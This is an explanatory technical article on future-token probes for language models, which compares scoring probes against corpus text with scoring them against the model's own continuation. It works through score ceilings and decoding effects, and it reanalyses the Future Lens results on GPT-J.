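# Future-token probes scored against corpus text or against the model's own continuation

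## What is a future-token probe, and which future can it predict?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers want to know whether a model's internal state at one token already contains information about later tokens, and how far ahead that information extends. One tool for this is a future-token probe, a small model trained to predict a token two or more places ahead from a single internal state of the language model.

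A future-token probe can be trained to predict either of two futures. One is the later words of an existing text that the language model is reading. The other is the model's own continuation, which the researcher gets by cutting the text off and letting the model write on. A correct prediction may come from the predictability of the text or from something this particular model has computed about its own output. A good score therefore needs further evidence before it supports a claim about what the model is going to do, or intends to do.

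### From a prefix to a next-token distribution

The prefix is the text that the model has read up to a given point. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, turns each token of the prefix into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as making two additions to the vector at each position. Attention first adds information drawn from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. A feed-forward network then computes the second addition from the updated vector alone. A hidden state is the vector at one token's position after one layer. A 40-layer model computes 400 hidden states for a ten-token prefix, and a future-token probe typically takes one as input.

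Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state does not depend on the words that follow. A probe that predicts those words from the hidden state therefore cannot be using information leaked from them.

After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score $z_v$ for every token $v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

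$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens. The model outputs only a distribution of this kind at each step. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase that a model predicts the best next word, because picking a word from the distribution is a separate decision with its own rules.

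### Free generation and teacher forcing

The simplest rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* using three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. The softmax formula gives them probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Greedy decoding takes the top token every time, while sampling takes it about seven times in ten. The scores can also be divided by a number called the temperature before the softmax is applied. A low temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding, and a high one makes the probabilities more equal.

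Whichever rule picks the token, the model adds it to the prefix and computes a new distribution from the longer text. Repeating this process is called free generation, and the resulting text is the model's own continuation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that everything beyond the next token depends on the model's own earlier outputs as well as on the original prefix. Greedy decoding gives one continuation per prefix, while sampling can give a different one on every run. A sampled continuation rarely matches the greedy one for long. For example, if the top token had a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, a sampled run would match the greedy one for all ten about once in 2,900 attempts.

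In teacher forcing, the model receives the words of an existing text at every step, even when it would have written different ones. Developers train language models this way, adjusting the model to raise the probability of the true next word. Researchers also use teacher forcing to collect hidden states, since a single pass over a document yields a state for every token. The corpus continuation is the text that follows the prefix in that document.

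Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that debates about language models often confuse teacher forcing with free generation. Their arithmetic shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a model departs from a given text with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. In free generation, its chance of reproducing $L$ tokens exactly is about $(1-\epsilon)^L$, or 13% for a 1% error rate and 200 tokens. Under teacher forcing, the same model returns to the text after every error, because its next input comes from the text and not from its own output. In ordinary prose many next words are reasonable, so the corpus continuation and the model's own continuation usually diverge much sooner than in this example.

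### Reading a hidden state

The oldest of the tools in this family, the logit lens, applies the model's last step too early. It takes the hidden state $h$ from a middle layer, rescales it with the model's final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{LayerNorm}[h]\,W_U$$

This gives the next-token distribution the model would have produced if the remaining layers had added nothing. The method needs no training, but it assumes that the middle layers store information in the same form as the last layer, which may not be true.

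The tuned lens corrects for that. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) add a learned affine transformation for each layer $\ell$, giving $\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$. They fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the result matches the distribution at the model's final layer. They explain that they did not train the lens on the actual next token in the text because doing so would reward it for learning information that the model lacks. The choice between scoring a probe against the text and scoring it against the model therefore arises even for the next token.

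Both lenses stay with the next token. A future-token probe moves the target further along, a step that Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, took by extending the two lenses to later positions. In its plainest form, which Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use, the probe is a single linear layer followed by a softmax:

$$q = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ to maximize the probability that $q$, a distribution over the vocabulary, assigns to the token $k$ places later.

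This formula doesn't specify where the later token comes from, so two probes of the same form can predict different things. Ma and Rui take passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, let the model continue them by greedy decoding, and train the probe to predict the tokens the model generates. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also uses the Pile and fits a linear map from a hidden state to a later token, but takes that token from the Pile text itself.

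### A breakfast, continued two ways

In this invented example, each word is one token. The prefix is "For breakfast she had toast and". The corpus text continues with "marmalade before the children woke", while the model, under greedy decoding, continues with "a cup of coffee". A researcher trains a probe on the hidden state at "and" to predict the token four places ahead.

| Places after the prefix | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
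|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus continuation | marmalade | before | the | children |
| Own continuation | a | cup | of | coffee |

Suppose that, partway through training, the probe gives "coffee" a probability of 0.60 and "children" a probability of 0.01. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave the target. The loss is therefore $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.5, if the target is "coffee" from the model's own continuation, and $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, if the target is "children" from the corpus. The next training step raises the target word's score and lowers every other word's score in proportion to its probability, so with the corpus target, the score for "coffee" falls the most. If the researcher instead counts how often the probe's top guess is right, "coffee" is correct when scored against the model's continuation and incorrect when scored against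 the corpus.

Conversely, a probe that predicted "children" would match the corpus but would be wrong about what this model writes next.

Over many thousands of prefixes, a probe's probabilities move towards the frequencies in its training data. A probe trained on corpus text therefore learns which words human writers use in fourth position after prefixes that produce similar hidden states, while one trained on the model's own continuations learns which words the model uses there.

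If the model samples, one run might continue with "a cup of coffee" and the next with "a glass of juice". The random draw happens outside the network, after the hidden state at "and" has been computed, so that state can encode at most the probability of "coffee", not the outcome of the draw.

Some studies use a target that mixes the text and the model. A researcher can feed the model the corpus words "marmalade before the" and record what it predicts in fourth place, which might be "children" or "bus". The model makes this prediction, but for a sentence it would not have written. This target is attractive because it takes less compute. One pass over the text yields a prediction at every position, whereas the model's own continuation requires a separate run of generation from each prefix. Training and scoring can also use different targets. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological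 Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), which studies the choice between "a" and "an", trains a probe to match the model's output distribution at the article, then checks whether the probe's top guesses include the word that actually follows in the test sentence. To interpret a reported accuracy, a reader has to know both what the probe was trained to match and what counted as a correct answer.

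### Predictable, encoded or chosen

Suppose the probe predicts "coffee" and the model then writes "coffee". Concluding from this that the model had "coffee" stored from the word "and" onwards conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the later word is predictable from the prefix. Anyone who reads "For breakfast she had toast and" can guess, without access to the model, that "coffee" may appear within a few words. This predictability comes from the language and from what people usually have for breakfast, so it would exist even if the model did no forward-looking computation.

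A stronger claim is that the hidden state carries information about the later word. A probe that beats guesses made without the state is evidence for this, but the result could have several explanations. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three for the related case in which a probe recovers possible future states: the hidden state may encode general relations between things, the network may have computed the consequences as it ran, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer itself. In the breakfast case, the state might record only that the meal is breakfast, and the probe would supply the coffee because it learned in training that the two often go together.

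*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) uses the term "pre-caching" for computing features that don't help with the current prediction but may help with later ones. Under the rival "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the features that best serve the current prediction happen to serve later predictions too. A record of the topic "breakfast" would be a breadcrumb, since it helps predict both the word after "and" and the fourth word. Because a probe can succeed on breadcrumbs alone, the term lookahead is best kept for information about later output that the model has computed in advance and that goes beyond what the next token needs.

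The strongest claim is that an internal state at "and" already determines that "coffee" is coming, and that the model produces "a cup of" because those words lead to it. Such a state can be called an intention, with no claim about experience, because it causes a particular later output and shapes the words before it. But the model may also produce the same words without such a state. It may put "a" after "and" because "a" is common there, then "cup" because cups are common at breakfast, then "of", with "coffee" determined only at the fourth step. A probe at "and" could score equally well in both cases.

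Probing alone cannot distinguish these histories. As Ferrando and colleagues note, an accurate probe shows a correlation between a hidden state and a label, but gives no evidence that the model uses the information. Ma and Rui, who study rhyming couplets, define separate terms for the two findings. A position holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can recover the coming rhyme word from it substantially better than from other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its hidden state with one from a run aimed at a different rhyme redirects what the model writes. In the breakfast example, the corresponding experiment would replace the hidden state at "and" with one from a run that was heading toward orange juice. If that state already governs the end of the phrase, the model should write "glass" instead of "cup", and then a different drink.

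## How well could any probe score against each target?

A future-token probe with 58% accuracy may be as good as possible or poor, depending on which token counts as correct. Some targets depend on random draws that no probe can predict. The score ceiling for a target is the best accuracy any predictor could reach given the whole prefix. This ceiling can differ between corpus text and the model's own continuation, even when the model has learned the text's probabilities perfectly.

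### Four targets and their ceilings

Write $s$ for the prefix and $p(v \mid s)$ for the probability that token $v$ comes next in the text. The model's own next-token distribution is $q(v \mid s)$. Multiplying next-token probabilities gives the probability of a longer continuation:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_k \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_j \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

The same rule turns $q$ into a distribution over the continuations the model can sample. Each target below is the token $k$ places after the prefix, so $k=1$ is the next token.

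The corpus token, $X_k$, is the one that stands at that place in the document. The prefix leaves the tokens in between open, so the probability that $X_k$ is $v$ is a sum over every way of filling them:

$$p_k(v \mid s) = \sum_{x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}} p(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1} \mid s)\; p(v \mid s, x_1,\dots,x_{k-1})$$

The usual name for this sum is marginalising over the intermediate tokens.

The teacher-forced prediction, $T_k$, is the model's top choice at that place when the researcher feeds in the true tokens in between:

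$$T_k = \arg\max_v\, q(v \mid s, X_1,\dots,X_{k-1})$$

The probability that $T_k$ is $v$ is the total probability, under $p$, of all the intermediate sequences after which the model ranks $v$ highest.

The greedy token, $G_k$, is the last token of a $k$-step greedy continuation:

$$G_j = \arg\max_v\, q(v \mid s, G_1,\dots,G_{j-1}), \qquad j = 1,\dots,k$$

The sampled token, $Y_k$, comes from a continuation that the model draws at random from $q$. Its distribution, $q_k(v \mid s)$, has the same formula as $p_k$ with $q$ in place of $p$.

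The ceiling follows from one observation. A predictor that sees only $s$ has to commit to a guess, and the guess is right with whatever probability the target has of taking that value. The best guess is the most probable value. Choosing at random between several guesses gives an average of their chances, which cannot exceed the best of them. Averaging over prefixes gives

$$\text{ceiling} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_v P(\text{target} = v \mid s)\Big]$$

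The probability inside the brackets is $p_k(v \mid s)$ for the corpus token and $q_k(v \mid s)$ for the sampled token. The ceiling for the greedy token is always 1.00, because the prefix and the model determine that token, given a fixed rule for ties. Anyone with a copy of the model can reach this ceiling by running the model for $k$ steps.

No predictor can have an average training loss below the entropy of the target given the prefix, $-\sum_v P(v \mid s)\ln P(v \mid s)$ averaged over prefixes. This entropy is zero when the target is the greedy token and usually above zero for the other targets.

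### Two worked cases

Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A comes C with probability 0.9 or D with probability 0.1. After B comes C with probability 0.1 or D with probability 0.9. The model's distribution matches the text's exactly, so $q = p$, and the target is two tokens ahead.

C can follow either A or B, so its probability is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$, which leaves 0.42 for D. The best guess for the corpus token is therefore C, with a ceiling of 0.58. The sampled token has the same distribution, so it has the same ceiling. The teacher-forced prediction is C whenever the text has A and D whenever it has B, so guessing C succeeds with probability 0.60. This is slightly higher than 0.58 because taking the model's top choice removes the randomness at the last step. Greedy decoding removes the randomness at both steps. The model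 picks A and then C, so a probe that guesses C is always right.

Suppose the B branch is split in two, so that the next token is A (0.4), B (0.3) or B′ (0.3), and B′ behaves exactly like B. B and B′ could be near-synonyms such as "big" and "large". D has probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. Greedy decoding still starts with A, because A is the most likely single token, and then picks C.

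| Target two tokens ahead | Ceiling, A or B | Best guess | Ceiling, A, B or B′ | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus token | 0.58 | C | 0.58 | D |
| Sampled token | 0.58 | C | 0.58 | D |
| Teacher-forced prediction | 0.60 | C | 0.60 | D |
| Greedy token | 1.00 | C | 1.00 | C |

The ceilings are the same in both cases, but in the split case the best prediction for greedy text differs from the best prediction for the other targets. A probe that perfectly predicts the greedy token scores 0.42 against the corpus, and the best possible corpus probe scores zero against the greedy token. This happens because D is the likelier token two places ahead when its probability is added up over two different paths, while greedy decoding follows only one path, which ends in C. A full search for the likeliest pair would also end in C, since the pair A C has probability 0.36, more than any other pair.

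The split case also shows that probes at separate distances can each be as accurate as possible and still, when read together, give an unlikely continuation. The best guess one place ahead is A and the best guess two places ahead is D, but the text contains A followed by D only 4% of the time.

The ceiling can be lower for the teacher-forced target than for the corpus token. Suppose there are three equally likely next tokens, and each is followed by a different token with probability 0.51 and by D with probability 0.49. The best guess for the corpus token is D, so the ceiling for that target is 0.49. The teacher-forced prediction is never D. It is each of the three other tokens equally often, so its ceiling is 0.33.

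### Estimating the ceilings of a real model

In the worked cases, the sum over intermediate tokens has two or three terms. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that computing the exact distribution $K$ steps ahead takes about $V^{K-1}$ model evaluations for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a single prefix would need about 50,000 evaluations at two tokens ahead and 2.5 billion at three.

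Researchers therefore estimate the distribution. The crudest way is to sample many continuations and count the tokens that appear at position $k$. Boyd and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which here means sampling only the first $k-1$ tokens, taking the probability the model then assigns to $v$, and averaging over the samples. Across four GPT-2 prefixes, this had about a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same computation. They also tried beam search, which adds up the probabilities of the most probable paths and ignores the rest, so its total is always too low. The size of the shortfall depends on how widely the model spreads its probability. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) reports a median relative error of 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling in tests on GPT-2 four tokens ahead.

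Sampling also tends to overestimate the ceiling, because the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too large. If two tokens are equally likely and a researcher counts ten sampled continuations, the more frequent token will have an average share of about 0.62, although the true ceiling is 0.50. With too few samples, a probe that reaches the true ceiling would appear to fall short of it.

The ceiling for the corpus token is harder to find because nobody knows $p$. But any predictor that uses only the prefix gives a lower bound on it, and the model itself is a strong predictor. In *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference*, Mehra, Alonso Garcia and Mauch (2025) calculated the model's distribution two tokens ahead by marginalising over the next token, keeping only the most likely candidates that together held 99% of the probability. They fine-tuned Pythia models on German-to-English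 translation and checked whether the reference translation's token was among the five most likely. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had the reference token in its top five 88% of the time for the next position and 78% for the one after it. A 410-million-parameter model reached 83% and 68%.

Much of the text two tokens ahead is predictable from the prefix, at least in translation, where the German sentence determines much of what follows. Mehra and colleagues found that accuracy varied strongly with the kind of text and rose with model size. They attribute the rise to larger models concentrating their probability on fewer candidates for the next token, which leaves fewer candidates to sum over when predicting the token after it. They evaluated only 20 tokens from each of 50 sentences, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

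### When corpus and own continuation give equal scores

In the worked cases, the corpus token and the sampled token had the same ceiling. Every probe, not just the best one, has the same expected score on both if the model matches the text distribution exactly, it samples at temperature 1 (from $q$ without rescaling), and both continuations start from the same set of corpus prefixes.

To prove it, let $S$ be a randomly chosen prefix. For any prefix $s$ and any continuation $x_1,\dots,x_k$,

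$$P(S{=}s,\,X_{1:k}{=}x) = P(s)\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_j \mid s, x_{<j}) = P(s)\prod_{j=1}^{k} q(x_j \mid s, x_{<j}) = P(S{=}s,\,Y_{1:k}{=}x)$$

The middle step uses $p = q$. The hidden state is a function of the prefix, $H = h(S)$, so the pair $(H, X_{1:k})$ has the same joint distribution as the pair $(H, Y_{1:k})$. A probe $f$ sees only $H$, and its expected score is an average over one of these joint distributions:

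$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score}(f(H), X_k)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{score}(f(H), Y_k)]$$

The argument holds for accuracy, top-five accuracy and log loss. It also applies to training. Examples from the two sources have the same distribution, so probes trained on one do not differ systematically from probes trained on the other. The chain-rule part of the proof shows that a predictor with the right conditional probabilities generates samples that follow the distribution of the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan give this as a standard defence of next-token prediction.

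A probe can have the same average score against both targets even when their tokens often differ. In the A-or-B case, the average scores are identical, but the document and the model draw their tokens independently. Their tokens two places ahead match with probability $0.58^2 + 0.42^2$, or about 51%, so they differ at almost half of such positions.

If a model matched the distribution of its corpus, switching the target from corpus text to the model's own samples would not help a researcher measure the model's plans rather than the predictability of language. A score on either target would be open to the same explanations.

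Real models match their text only approximately. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, supply a bound that covers this situation. They consider any yes-or-no test that looks at a prefix and the next $k$ tokens, and ask how much more often it returns "yes" on model samples than on real text. A probe's accuracy fits the definition, with "yes" meaning that the probe's guess matches the $k$-th token. If $\delta$ is the model's average excess loss per token (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, divided by the document length), the bound becomes

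$$|\text{score on samples} - \text{score on corpus}| \le \sqrt{k\,\delta/2}$$

If a model's excess loss is 0.01 nats per token, the two scores can differ by at most 10 percentage points at two tokens ahead and 20 at eight. The actual gap may be far smaller, but even a very low excess loss doesn't rule out a noticeable gap several tokens ahead.

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an older bound that applies to any bounded property of a whole generated sequence but weakens as the sequence grows. Cao and Vempala avoid this by restarting from real text and looking at only $k$ tokens. They also prove that minimising next-token loss can by itself produce a model whose samples pass all tests up to a given size. That theorem concerns recurrent networks rather than transformers, and it may not apply to probes at all, because a probe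 has to run the language model to obtain the hidden state and is therefore a test at least as large as the model.

### What makes the scores differ

Four things break the equality: the decoding rule, the model's errors, post-training and the source of the prefix.

The decoding rule can change the ceiling without changing the hidden state. Halving the temperature squares the next-token probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the ceiling for the sampled token from 0.58 to 0.69 in the A-or-B case. Lowering the temperature can also lower the ceiling. In the case with B′, it first reduces the combined probability of the two routes to D, and the ceiling falls from 0.58 to 0.50 at a temperature of about 0.42, where C and D are equally likely. Below that temperature, C is the best guess and the ceiling rises towards 1.00. Rules that discard unlikely tokens before sampling also change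 the ceiling. Greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text, which simple methods can predict more easily.

Errors in the model alter the scores even at temperature 1. If the model gives A a probability of 0.7 when its probability in the corpus is 0.6, a probe that always guesses C scores 0.66 on the model's samples and 0.58 on the corpus. Errors also build up as the model continues from its own output. Braverman and colleagues expressed GPT-2's uncertainty as an effective number of plausible next words, which was 23.7 on real text and 61.2 in its own long generations.

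Later models have the same problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models of 0.4 to 72 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs and had them generate up to 1,024 more. The models' loss per token stayed level or fell slightly on human text, but entropy per token kept rising in the text they generated. Larger models did little better on prose, where the fitted trend implies that shrinking the gap between entropy and loss tenfold would take roughly ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster with size on code. They think the likeliest cause is that a model occasionally samples a rare token it has learned little about, which derails the text that follows.

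The entropy of the $k$-th token given only the prefix is at least as large as its entropy given the prefix and all the tokens in between. When the second entropy rises, the lowest loss any probe could reach on sampled text must eventually rise too. This matters mainly at long range, because Cao and colleagues expect an accurate model's entropy to start close to its loss on real text, and most probes predict only a few tokens ahead.

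Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, usually has the opposite effect. In the same experiments, instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and suitable replies, lowered the entropy of generated text and raised the loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy. An assistant's samples may therefore be easier to predict than the corpus at the same distance, even if the model has computed no more about its later words. The strength of this effect varied across model families, so it needs measuring for each model.

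The ceiling is an average over prefixes, so it depends on where the prefixes come from. The proof assumes that both continuations follow the same corpus prefixes. Taking hidden states from the middle of a long generated answer replaces those prefixes with the model's own writing, which may be more uniform or may have drifted. The reference continuation can also come from a model. For their tests of open-ended writing, Mehra and colleagues used passages generated by GPT-4o as the reference for Pythia and Llama models.

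Base-model errors tend to lower the highest score a probe can reach on sampled text, while post-training and greedy decoding tend to raise it. The sign of a gap between two published scores is therefore hard to interpret without knowing all four settings.

### Why a ceiling of 1.00 is no guide to the hidden state

The ceiling for the greedy token applies to a predictor with the whole prefix and unlimited computation, but a future-token probe has only one hidden state as input and usually a single linear layer.

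In a strict mathematical sense, the final hidden state almost certainly retains all the information in the prefix. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, for standard transformers with randomly initialised weights, different prompts produce different final hidden states at the last token with probability one, both before and after training. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. Since the final hidden state identifies the prefix, and the prefix determines the greedy continuation, the ceiling of 1.00 also applies to a probe that reads only that state. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and recovering a prompt is much harder than showing that its state is unique. Their recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position of a layer, and they leave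 efficient recovery from the last state alone to future work.

What a probe can extract is a separate quantity. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in code. The messages contain an opponent's plans, in the sense that unlimited computation would reveal them, but a reader who cannot break the code learns nothing. They define usable information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors:

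$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H)$ is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family reaches when it sees the hidden state $H$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest without it. The difference between the two is the ordinary Shannon mutual information when the family includes all possible predictors, but it can be close to zero when the family includes only linear probes, even if the hidden state fully determines the target. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a target in a highly nonlinear form.

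*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* includes a synthetic task in which information is present but a linear probe can't read it. The model receives random numbers $x$ and will later need $\sin(10x)$. The input determines the sine completely, but the correlation between the two is below $10^{-20}$, so a linear probe on the input can predict practically none of it. After one layer of a trained two-layer transformer, the hidden state correlates with the sine. The layer added no information in Shannon's sense, but it put the information into a form that a linear probe could use. Since the ceiling would be 1.00 both before and after that layer, lookahead is a claim about what the model has computed.

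Too little computation behind the hidden state may also limit a probe's score against a greedy continuation. The model runs the full network $k$ times to produce the $k$-th token, but only once to produce the hidden state at the end of the prefix. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), an idealised transformer of fixed depth that answers in a single run can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve, and generating intermediate tokens lets it solve more. If the continuation contains a long calculation, its final token can depend on steps that the model has not yet performed when the probe reads the state.

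Corpus text contains similar cases. Cao and Vempala mention a prompt that asks for the prime factors of a large number. The number determines its factors, so the ceiling for a correct document is 1.00. But if factoring is hard, as is usually assumed, a model of a given size will fail once the numbers are large enough.

A more powerful probe scores closer to the ceiling. A linear probe is a special case of a multi-layer one, so the best nonlinear result on given inputs is an upper bound for the linear one, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* notes for its own two-layer probes. A powerful enough probe would do the model's remaining computation itself. In the extreme case, the probe is a copy of the model and scores 1.00 on greedy text, regardless of what is readable from the hidden state.

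Measured scores can fall far below the ceiling. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on greedy continuations, a target whose ceiling is 1.00, and found that accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, accuracy at every layer of all three models was statistically indistinguishable from that of guessing the most frequent tokens without looking at the hidden state.

Mehra and colleagues found a shortfall far fewer tokens ahead, and with much more powerful probes. They froze a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained an extra transformer layer to predict the token two places ahead from the hidden states of the second-to-last layer. The correct token was in its top five 61% of the time, compared with 78% for marginalising. Part of that gap reflects fine-tuning throughout the layers, which only the marginalised model had received, but the same comparison for the next token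 shows a difference of less than three points. They suggest that the network has probably discarded information it would need for later tokens. Given the theorem on distinct hidden states, a more cautious reading is that the information was still there in principle, but that a full transformer layer could not extract it.

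## Did Future Lens predict the text or the model?

Future Lens predicted the model's output, as Pal and colleagues defined the task. They scored their methods against the tokens that GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter language model, would itself produce. But they took their prefixes from the Pile, GPT-J's training data, and kept only positions where the model's next token matched the text. They published no score against the text. Their results therefore can't distinguish information about this model's output from a good guess about how the passage continues.

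GPT-J dates from 2021, and the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, although researchers still cite and reuse it. In *Opening AI's Black Box*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with two of the authors, Koyena Pal explains that the project grew out of work on memorised text. She had noticed that a few tokens of a licence code could be enough for a model to reproduce the next 11 or 20 exactly, and she wondered whether a single hidden state might hold a shorter phrase, such as "New York City", as one unit.

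### Four ways to read one hidden state

Pal and colleagues label distances by $N$, the number of tokens the model has read after the prefix, so $N=0$ is the next token and $N=1$ is the one after it. In their running example, the prefix is "Madison Square Garden is located in", and GPT-J continues with "New" ($N=0$), "York" ($N=1$) and "City" ($N=2$). Each method starts from the hidden state for "in" at one of GPT-J's 28 layers.

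The direct vocabulary map is a linear probe. It turns the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state into a score for each of the 50,400 entries in GPT-J's vocabulary, using about 206 million weights. The hidden-state map is also linear but has only about 17 million weights. It predicts GPT-J's final-layer state $N$ tokens later, which GPT-J's own output layer then turns into a token. Pal and colleagues trained a separate copy of each map for every layer and distance.

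The fixed-prompt transplant uses GPT-J itself to decode the hidden state. Future Lens runs the model on an unrelated prompt, such as a polite request for more information about something. At the chosen layer, it replaces the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the state from "in", and the model finishes its computation. The prompt contains no hint of Madison Square Garden, so if GPT-J now predicts "New", the transplanted state must have carried that information.

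The learned-prompt transplant works the same way, except that ten trained vectors replace the words of the prompt. Training keeps GPT-J's weights fixed and adjusts the vectors to bring the distribution after the transplant as close as possible to the one GPT-J gave in the original context. Each layer has its own set of vectors. Pal recalls in the interview that she tried to translate the vectors back into words and got gibberish.

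### Which token counted as correct

The equations in Future Lens define GPT-J's continuation by greedy decoding, so the target at distance $N$ is the greedy token $G_{N+1}$, and a probe can score at most 1.00 against it.

Both of the study's measures, precision and surprisal, compare a method's prediction with GPT-J's output rather than with the next words of the Pile passage. Precision@1 is the share of positions where the method's top token is also GPT-J's top token. Precision@5 counts the method as right if its single top token is among GPT-J's top five. Top-five accuracy usually means that the one correct token is among a method's five guesses, so the two figures aren't comparable. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that GPT-J gives to the method's top token.

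The case for a greedy target rests on the paper's equations and wording. It remains unclear whether the released code follows them beyond the first token or takes the later tokens from the Pile passage, which would be cheaper. At $N=1$, however, GPT-J makes the same prediction either way. The study kept only positions where GPT-J's top next token was the one in the text, so $X_1 = G_1$ and

$$T_2 = \arg\max_v q(v \mid s, X_1) = \arg\max_v q(v \mid s, G_1) = G_2$$

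The teacher-forced prediction and the greedy token can differ only from $N=2$ onwards. Suppose the Pile passage reads "New York, above Penn Station", while GPT-J would generate "New York City". At $N=2$, GPT-J's input ends in "New York" in both cases, so it predicts "City" in both. At $N=3$, the input ends in either "New York City" or "New York," with a comma, so the prediction may change.

### What the data filter does

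Pal and colleagues trained the linear maps on 100,000 positions, used 10,000 of them for the learned prompts, and tested every method on another 1,000. An average of 535 tokens preceded each test position. All 1,000 test positions passed the filter, which required GPT-J to predict the next token of the passage correctly. The researchers say this simplified their analysis of how a hidden state encodes short runs of tokens.

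The filter keeps only positions where GPT-J predicts the next token correctly, so the remaining text is more predictable. In an invented sample, half the positions are easy, and GPT-J is right about the next token at 90% of them. The other half are hard, and it is right at 30% of them. Of every 100 positions, the filter keeps 45 easy ones and 15 hard ones, so the easy share rises from 50% to 75%. If a probe predicts the token after next correctly at 70% of the easy positions and 20% of the hard ones, its score rises from 45% to 57.5%, even though the probe and the hidden states haven't changed.

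The filter also discards every position where the model and the text disagree about the next token. The two can still disagree about later tokens, as with the comma and "City", but the study doesn't score those cases separately. Where the two continuations agree, a method gets the same score whether it predicts from what usually follows in Pile text or from something GPT-J has computed about its own output. Some of the test passages may also have been in GPT-J's training data, and memorisation would make the two continuations agree more often.

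### What the 48% figure measures

The table gives each method's best accuracy across the layers, in percent, from Pal and colleagues.

| Method | N=0 | N=1 | N=2 | N=3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned-prompt transplant | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed-prompt transplant | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Hidden-state map | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Direct vocabulary map | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

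The published version of this table has four numbers in each row but only three headings, $N=1$ to $N=3$, so a reader could mistake 97% for the accuracy two tokens ahead. The abstract's claim of more than 48% accuracy for later tokens matches the table only if the leftmost number is for $N=0$.

The baseline at $N=1$ is a bigram model, which predicts a word from the one before it using counts from 900,000 Pile documents. It scored 20.1%, less than half the learned prompt's 48.4%. With 1,000 test positions, the 95% margin of error on 48.4% is about three points. Reporting only the best of 28 layers slightly inflates each method's score.

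The linear maps get worse with distance, as one would expect if a hidden state holds less information about tokens further away. The fixed-prompt transplant improves from 20.8% at $N=1$ to 36.5% at $N=3$, probably because the transplanted run receives more of the text as input. According to the paper's equations, GPT-J receives all the preceding tokens of the original continuation as ordinary input, so it predicts "York" from the transplanted state and the word "New". At $N=3$ it has three supplied tokens. The learned-prompt runs also receive these tokens, in both training and testing, but the linear maps do not.

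The 48.4% is therefore the accuracy of a hidden state and the next token together, although the abstract describes it as prediction through a single hidden state. Pal and colleagues report no control experiment that measures how much the hidden state contributes. Such a control would keep the prompt and the supplied tokens but transplant a state from an unrelated passage, and any remaining accuracy would come from the supplied tokens.

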